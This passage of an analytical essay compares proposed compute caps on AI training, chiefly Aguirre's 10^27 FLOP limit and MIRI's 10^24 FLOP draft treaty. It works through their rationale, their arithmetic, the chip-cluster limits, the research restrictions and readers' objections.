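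Below the caps, duties would increase with size and capability. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. For a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, the national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training. The developer would also be liable for any harm the system did, even without proof of negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by keeping the system at or below a tenth of each cap, or 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s.

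Aguirre counts more operations than most other authors do. His total includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the operations used to produce an answer. If a model learned from the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. If a company trained two models with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each and then used both to teach a third, small one, each large model would be legal, but the small one's total would exceed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and break the cap. This rule would block one of the main ways developers match expensive models cheaply. It would also require them to know the compute behind every model whose outputs they use, information that companies often keep secret.

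Aguirre's first version of the plan was less permissive. His November 2023 essay *Close the Gates* set the two limits at N yottaFLOP (N × 10^24 FLOP) and M petaFLOP/s (M × 10^15 FLOP/s), without giving values for N and M. In a note, he used 10 for both as an example, to show that the limits would hardly affect owners of consumer graphics cards.

| | Example in the 2023 essay | Cap in the 2025 essay | Increase |
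|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 100 times |
| Running speed | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10,000 times |

The 2023 example was about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Aguirre wrote then that systems comparable to the best of the day were probably manageable, and he wanted to stop at that level. In 2025 he narrowed the caps' purpose to preventing superintelligence. He conceded that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level systems "unless it is quite low", and left those systems to liability law and licensing. Leaving them to other rules would justify a higher cap, though he doesn't give this as his reason.

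### Where 10^27 and 10^20 come from

Aguirre explains his choice of 10^27 in a single sentence in a note, writing that the amount is "larger than any currently trained AI system" and that a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute. Alstott had also used the frontier as his reference point when he recommended 10^26 to the Senate in 2023, but he was choosing a threshold for security rules rather than for a ban.

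The description was accurate, but the cap of 10^27 FLOP was only 2.2 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI had released the month before. If the largest training runs had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they would have reached the cap in about six months. But the estimated training compute for Grok 4, released that summer, was only about half the cap. Both estimates count compute more narrowly than Aguirre does, so the two models may be closer to his cap than these figures suggest.

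He gives no reason for 10^20 FLOP/s where he proposes it, but two possible reasons can be inferred. One comes from another note in the essay, where he estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and that a competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have to run at around 10^20 FLOP/s. A cap at this level would stop a reasoning system from thinking much faster than people do, which fits his aim of preventing AI from "operating too quickly". He may also have taken the number from Biden's order, which set its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second.

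If human speed is the standard, one of his calculations needs correcting. He estimates that GPT-4 matches the pace of human thought at about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming 560 trillion operations per token and seven tokens a second. But GPT-4 reportedly has 280 billion active parameters, and at two operations for each, it needs only 560 billion operations per token, a thousandth of his figure. At seven tokens a second, that is about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A system at the speed cap could therefore do the work of about 25 million copies of GPT-4 writing at human speed. If his o3 estimate assumes the same number of operations per token, it is too high by a similar factor, and the cap would allow reasoning far faster than a person's.

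Aguirre's proposal also leaves unclear whether the speed cap applies to each output or to the whole cluster. He defines the rate as the compute used for the next output divided by the time it takes, but approximates it by the speed of the whole cluster. A company could answer millions of customers at once under the definition, because each answer uses little compute, but it would break the cap under the approximation if it served one model from more than about 100,000 H100s.

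A cluster running at the 10^20 FLOP/s cap would reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, which is a normal length for a large training run. His reporting thresholds of 10^18 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP have the same ratio.

### The case for a high cap

A cap above the frontier doesn't require any company to withdraw a product. Miotti and Wasil's draft would have banned even the possession of GPT-4, whereas Aguirre's cap leaves every model known in March 2025 legal. A low cap can also spare existing models if it exempts them. MIRI's draft agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP but would let people keep using models created before the agreement, including larger ones. Developers could not train replacements above the cap.

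Very large runs are also easier to detect. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 260,000 H100s, a thousand times as many as a run of 10^24. The consumer graphics card in Aguirre's 2023 note would take almost 100,000 years to reach 10^27. He adds that governments could verify compliance through the handful of companies that make advanced chips. But a developer could divide a forbidden run into smaller ones, so inspectors would also have to monitor computing well below the cap. Aguirre would have developers register runs from 10^25 FLOP, and clusters of about 1,000 H100s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing.

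Aguirre also thinks people can get nearly all the benefits of AI from controllable tools. Some of his examples, such as AlphaFold, took so little compute that almost any cap would allow them. The argument favours a cap of 10^27 FLOP over one of 10^24 mainly because developers have often used more than 10^24 FLOP to train general-purpose tools such as advanced coding assistants.

The Centre for Future Generations and Al Ramiah and colleagues both suggest that a number already in law may be easier to agree on. This supports 10^25 or 10^26 but not 10^27, which Aguirre did not take from any law. The argument is also weaker for a ban than for a reporting rule, because governments in the EU accepted 10^25 as the point where safety duties begin, without agreeing to give up models above it.

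### Whether a cap above the frontier stops anything

When Aguirre proposed his training cap, it would not have stopped any known training run. Critics can say that such a cap lets governments claim to have acted while companies carry on as planned.

Aguirre answers that a limit has to come before the dangerous system exists, because once a company has spent heavily on a model, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. His 2023 essay adds that even an imperfect cap would create institutions and precedents that governments could use for a stricter one later. Chips that need permission to work and a register of large training runs would be useful at any threshold, and governments would need time to build them.

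This answer holds if the next step in capability requires a larger training run. It may not, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute. If governments had adopted a limit of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 and left it there, developers could by December 2026 have legally trained a model that would have taken about 7 × 10^27 FLOP with early-2025 methods, assuming that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold a year. If it falls sixfold, the figure is about 2 × 10^28. These are roughly 15 and 50 times Grok 3's training compute.

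Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says that at such a rate a cap on the most capable systems would not stay useful for very long. Most estimates of the rate for language models are higher. He would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, but he gives no schedule, and the copy of *Keep the Future Human* on the essay's website still has 10^27 and 10^20. If an agency did lower the cap, the cap would soon apply to models that companies already sell, and governments would face the resistance they had avoided by starting with a high cap.

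MIRI agrees that today's frontier models do not yet pose the danger a cap is meant to prevent, but it set its threshold a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. They disagree mainly about how much room to leave for better methods and for mistakes about where the danger begins.

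## 2025 and 2026: a limit set below the frontier, and calls that name no number

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the draft agreement that contains MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version published in May 2026, gives the premise that if anyone builds such a system with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Under the agreement, the United States and China would therefore lead a coalition of states to prevent anyone from building one until somebody knows how to do it safely, which could take decades.

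The draft sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold).
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further (the Strict Post-training Threshold).
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) needs permission first, and inspectors may watch the run.

To get permission, a government has to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. It can also make exceptions for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP.

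People could keep using every model created before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. They think a ban on use would be unenforceable because anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, but that governments can still stop developers from making large changes to them. The agreement would therefore limit further training to 10^23 FLOP. They put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at about 4 × 10^24. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest that the extra training took several times 10^23 FLOP, which the agreement would forbid.

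The post-training limit applies to each run, and the definitions don't say whether successive runs on the same model add up, as training stages do under the EU's "cumulative" count. A developer could try to improve an old model in several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Inspectors could refuse to approve the series, but a developer who kept each run below 10^22 FLOP wouldn't need their approval.

The draft has a more careful rule on number formats than the 2023 treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations. It requires developers to count either the operations they perform or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Switching to 8 bits therefore doesn't help them stay under the cap, although it still saves time.

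### The treaty on a book's website

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in March 2023 for a falling ceiling on compute without naming a level, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in September 2025. The book's website has its own treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same three numbers as MIRI's November draft and much of the same wording, and differs mainly in who makes the decisions.

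| | Treaty on the book's website | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | May start if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days | May start only with written approval from both countries' inspectors |
| Training methods above 10^22 FLOP | No list of permitted methods | Only methods on an approved list |
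| Lasting changes to the thresholds | Majority of the council | No objection from either country |

If the agency is too busy to answer by the deadline, the book's treaty lets the run go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. Under MIRI's November draft, the run cannot go ahead without an answer. Article IV of the book's treaty also requires a two-thirds vote of the council for any exception to the training limits, while MIRI's draft lets the technical body grant exceptions unless one of the two powers vetoes them.

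The last row of the table matters most for the future of the threshold. In both texts, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If the technical body lowered the cap to 10^23 because training had become more efficient, and China or the United States objected, the cap would return to 10^24 after 30 days.

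### Why 10^24

MIRI aims to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Finding the right limit would require knowing how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a system that can do AI research by itself, and nobody knows either amount.

Scaling laws alone are not enough to calculate it. Companies use them to forecast from small experiments how a large model will turn out, but they predict only the model's average error in guessing text. To say what a model with a given error could do in the world, a forecaster has to connect the error to something else. One suggestion is to ask how hard it would be to distinguish the model's output from a person's. Another is to use benchmark scores, but the benchmark has to resemble real work, which is notoriously hard to achieve.

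Even a reliable link between training compute and capabilities would hold only for the methods and data used in the experiments. Both are improving quickly, so a curve fitted today is a poor guide to what 10^25 FLOP will produce in three years. MIRI thinks forecasters could make firmer predictions once a halt had stopped that progress. Governments would therefore have to choose the threshold before they had the best evidence for it.

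MIRI argues that existing models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. It notes that AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It also cites anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI's announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI does not claim to know how capable these models are, since tests often fail to reveal everything a model can do.

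MIRI concludes from this uncertainty that the limit should be conservative. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is right to brake hard. Scher (2025) uses the same comparison to argue against plans to continue right up to the edge, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft was finished.

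The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes in the cliff. Scher and colleagues try to reach less certain readers by arguing that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. But a reader who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand has no reason to accept such a strict limit, particularly as the agreement has large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues name several: people would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers.

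They have a better answer to someone who accepts the risk but would rather wait for clearer signs of danger. Until a dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to prevent large training runs and can leave people free to use the models they have. Once one exists, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Waiting would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret data centres.

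The draft agreement would let any model trained before it takes effect stay in use, however large. Scher and colleagues considered this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. But an agreement signed later would also permit whatever developers had trained by then, giving them a strong reason to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

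### How much room the number leaves

The uncertainty is a reason for a low cap, but not for 10^24 specifically. Scher and colleagues choose that level by looking at existing models. It is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. It is also below the level at which they expect models trained with the methods of that time to be dangerous, and they say it leaves a buffer for better methods.

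MIRI describes the same 10^24 FLOP threshold both as a little below the training compute of some near-frontier models and as far below that of today's frontier models. Both descriptions are correct, because the cap is a quarter of R1's estimated training compute but about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. Developers can match the capability of the efficient Chinese models with training compute just above the cap, and without any limit they could train at the scale of the largest American models.

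MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one to two years later, between late 2026 and late 2027. Until then, developers would be free to improve their methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match R1 with 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months. The cap would then permit new models as capable as R1, which it would have forbidden when MIRI wrote the proposal.

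The following rough calculation of how long the buffer would last is not MIRI's. MIRI believed that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. One of the best of them, GPT-5, probably took around 10^26 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^24 is a hundredth of that, so new models under the cap should stay below GPT-5's level until training becomes a hundred times more efficient. The table shows how many years that would take and compares this cap with two others.

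| Cap (FLOP) | If required compute falls 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 10^24 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^23 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

If negotiations take two years, a cap of 10^25 FLOP is low enough only at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, while a cap of 10^24 is low enough at rates of up to ten times a year. At 20 times a year, Scher's estimate of how fast others catch up with an existing capability, even 10^24 would be too high before the agreement started. This is a reasonable case for preferring 10^24 to 10^25, but it depends on a guess about GPT-5's compute and assumes that the cap should keep models below GPT-5's level.

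MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems. It hopes that these lie some way above the present frontier, but recommends staying below the frontier because it can't tell how far above it the danger begins. By contrast, someone worried about unemployment might want to stop every advance beyond current models, because even a small one could eliminate jobs.

The number is the same as in the treaty draft of November 2023, but two years of better methods had made it less strict by the time MIRI adopted it. MIRI does not mention the 2023 draft as a source when it explains the figure. Miotti and Wasil had compared their cap with ChatGPT, while MIRI compares its own with the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

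MIRI says that adopting the thresholds would be "a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. It calls the figures its best guess and expects negotiators to give them much more thought.

Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents for a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. In 1974, the same two countries had agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, partly to hinder the development of bigger warheads. Governments do sometimes accept numerical limits below their current level, but the naval powers could count each other's ships and knew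 what a ship of a given size could do. MIRI's draft is less demanding in one respect, since no country has to scrap an existing model. As a result, a country with a model far above the cap keeps it, while a country without one may not build an equal.

### Sixteen chips and two years

A cap on total operations needs a second limit, on the number of chips people may own without supervision. In MIRI's draft, this limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of larger clusters would have to keep them in declared facilities open to inspectors. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which it calls unprecedentedly long. Somebody might notice the training run in that time.

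Each chip must perform about 10^15 operations per second to finish the training in 730 days. Scher and colleagues get this speed by assuming 8-bit training at 50 percent utilisation, conditions they call realistic but optimistic. The same speed in 16-bit training would require an H100 to run at full capacity, which no developer sustains in practice. At 40 percent utilisation, 16-bit training would take about five years.

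The optimistic figure is the right one for an inspector to use, because the agreement has to withstand a cheater who is good at training models. The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP in 16 bits at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 10 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | 5 years |
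| 64 | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 29 days |

The cluster limit protects the ban on new large models much better than it protects the other two thresholds. An owner of 16 unsupervised chips could pass the Monitored Threshold in a week, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In 73 days, the same owner could exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an old model, if the model fits in the chips' memory. A training run of that length is ordinary and would not attract attention.

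A cheater could also split a training run among several small clusters. Ten separate groups of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if linking them caused no loss of speed. Under the draft, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, and the limits on research would cover methods for training across scattered sites. But inspectors would first have to find out that the groups were connected. To make such schemes harder, the draft also limits the total memory of an unsupervised cluster to that of 16 H100s.

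In his August talk, Scher still set the limit at eight H100s, and the notes to the book's treaty say that 16 is twice the amount the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the coalition might have to return to eight, but a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They expect intelligence services to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They aren't sure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a higher limit would be easier to police, but says it chose not to give this much weight.

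### Limits on research

If developers kept finding better methods, the cap would gradually become ineffective, and so would the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it in this case.

Gradual progress is the most predictable problem, because it would eventually make ordinary home computers powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A similar jump under the agreement might leave no time to lower the cap. A completely different approach to AI might also need so little compute that no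 FLOP threshold would cover it.

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training outside monitored facilities, and work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to develop frontier models.

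Verifying the research ban is less hopeless than it sounds, because relatively few people do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. But a small group with a new idea and common hardware could escape notice, and Scher calls verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points. He adds that the task would change completely if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would then have to check what existing models were working on.

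The approved list of training methods connects the research rules to the FLOP thresholds. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check their code. Somebody who secretly discovered a better algorithm could not use it in a monitored run without revealing it. The technical body would also test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If these were more capable than older models of the same size, the body would know that methods had improved despite the ban and could propose a lower threshold.

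Nobody checks the methods used below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI describes a second gamble, that forbidden research will not make even 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence. The gap between the two thresholds gives some protection, because an illicit method would have to be a hundred times more efficient than the approved ones to do with 10^22 FLOP what they do with 10^24. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take a little over four years, and a few people working in secret should be slower than a whole industry working in the open. But over a halt lasting decades, even slow progress could add up to a factor of a hundred.

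The research rules also make the cap's exact level less important after the agreement begins. If they worked perfectly, 10^24 FLOP would produce the same capability in 2040 as on the first day, and governments would never have to lower the cap. The cap would weaken as quickly as any other fixed limit if the rules failed completely. MIRI's proposal therefore relies on the provision that is hardest to enforce, though the hundredfold buffer would give governments some time to react.

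### What readers objected to

One online reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that the EU's threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and California's a hundred times higher. Policymakers might reject a ban at 10^24 as too extreme, the reader said, since their own laws don't treat such models as a special risk. The reader supported the proposal and suspected that governments had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI's team agreed that the post could help here because it concentrated on safety, and hoped that current regulators would find it useful too.

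The European Commission justified 10^25 by naming the models it would capture, and Scott Wiener defended 10^26 as a way to leave existing models out. Neither of them calculated how much compute makes a model dangerous, and MIRI could not calculate it either. It also based its number on a comparison with existing models, and on a judgement about how large the margin should be. Since the laws' thresholds only trigger duties, a government can consistently ask for reports above 10^25 and believe that any ban should start lower.

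Another reader thought it possible to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 27 hours. No inspector could prevent that, so the reader wanted a plan that does not depend on preventing it. If this view is correct, the choice between 10^24 and 10^27 hardly matters, since both caps are far too high. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that the agreement would not be robust to a successful approach that needs far less compute. Only the draft's research rules address this case.

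A third reader found the limit of 16 chips too strict. The largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would take 1,981 years to do that much computation. Assuming a tenfold improvement in methods, the reader calculated that 64 chips would still take about 50 years to produce a frontier model, and thought this was safe enough.

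The arithmetic is correct. MIRI's team replied that 8-bit training would halve the times, and that the two sides disagreed mainly because the reader measured against 5 × 10^26 FLOP and MIRI against 10^24. With MIRI's cap, 64 chips could complete a forbidden run in six months. Someone else objected to the assumed tenfold improvement in training methods because methods had improved by more than that over the past 50 years. If methods improved threefold each year, developers would achieve a tenfold improvement in about two years. The reader's limit would therefore be safe only if the research ban held for most of the 50 years, while MIRI's smaller cluster limit leaves more margin if the ban fails.

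### A prohibition without a number

In October 2025, a month before MIRI's draft appeared, campaigners published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The statement defines the ban by capability and sets no compute threshold.

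The newer wording has the same weakness as "more powerful than GPT-4", because nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. It is easier to apply for now, since superintelligence is further from existing models than a slightly better GPT-4 was in 2023, which leaves fewer doubtful cases. But every company could sincerely say that its next model would not be superintelligent, and one of them could eventually be wrong.

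Scher and colleagues present their agreement as an example of what the prohibition could look like in practice. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so they add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training FLOP limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The EU also attaches a presumption to models above its threshold, but developers can contest it there, which they cannot do under MIRI's draft once they have broken the limit.

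Leaving the number out of a public appeal lets people who disagree about the cap sign it, though it is an inference that the organisers had this in mind. Aguirre and MIRI both want to prevent superintelligence, but their caps differ by a factor of a thousand. If the statement had named either cap, supporters of the other would have had to sign something they thought mistaken. Because it names neither, the signatures don't show how many people would accept a ban on new models at the level of R1. Some signatories may have wanted to stop only a distant and extreme form of AI.

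Scher and colleagues also sketch a path to their agreement in which the cap comes late. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin sharing information. In the second stage, they would notify each other before major training runs above "agreed thresholds", for which the sketch gives no figure. They would negotiate the ban on training above the Strict Threshold only in the third stage, and it would take effect in the fourth.

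Earlier arms control followed a similar order, which lets governments start with a reporting rule while there is no political will for a ban. But the delay uses up the margin. Even if efficiency only triples each year, four years of declarations and notifications would bring models trained with 10^24 FLOP close to GPT-5's level before the cap applied to anyone. To keep the margin MIRI wanted in 2025, negotiators would then have to set the cap near 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require permission.
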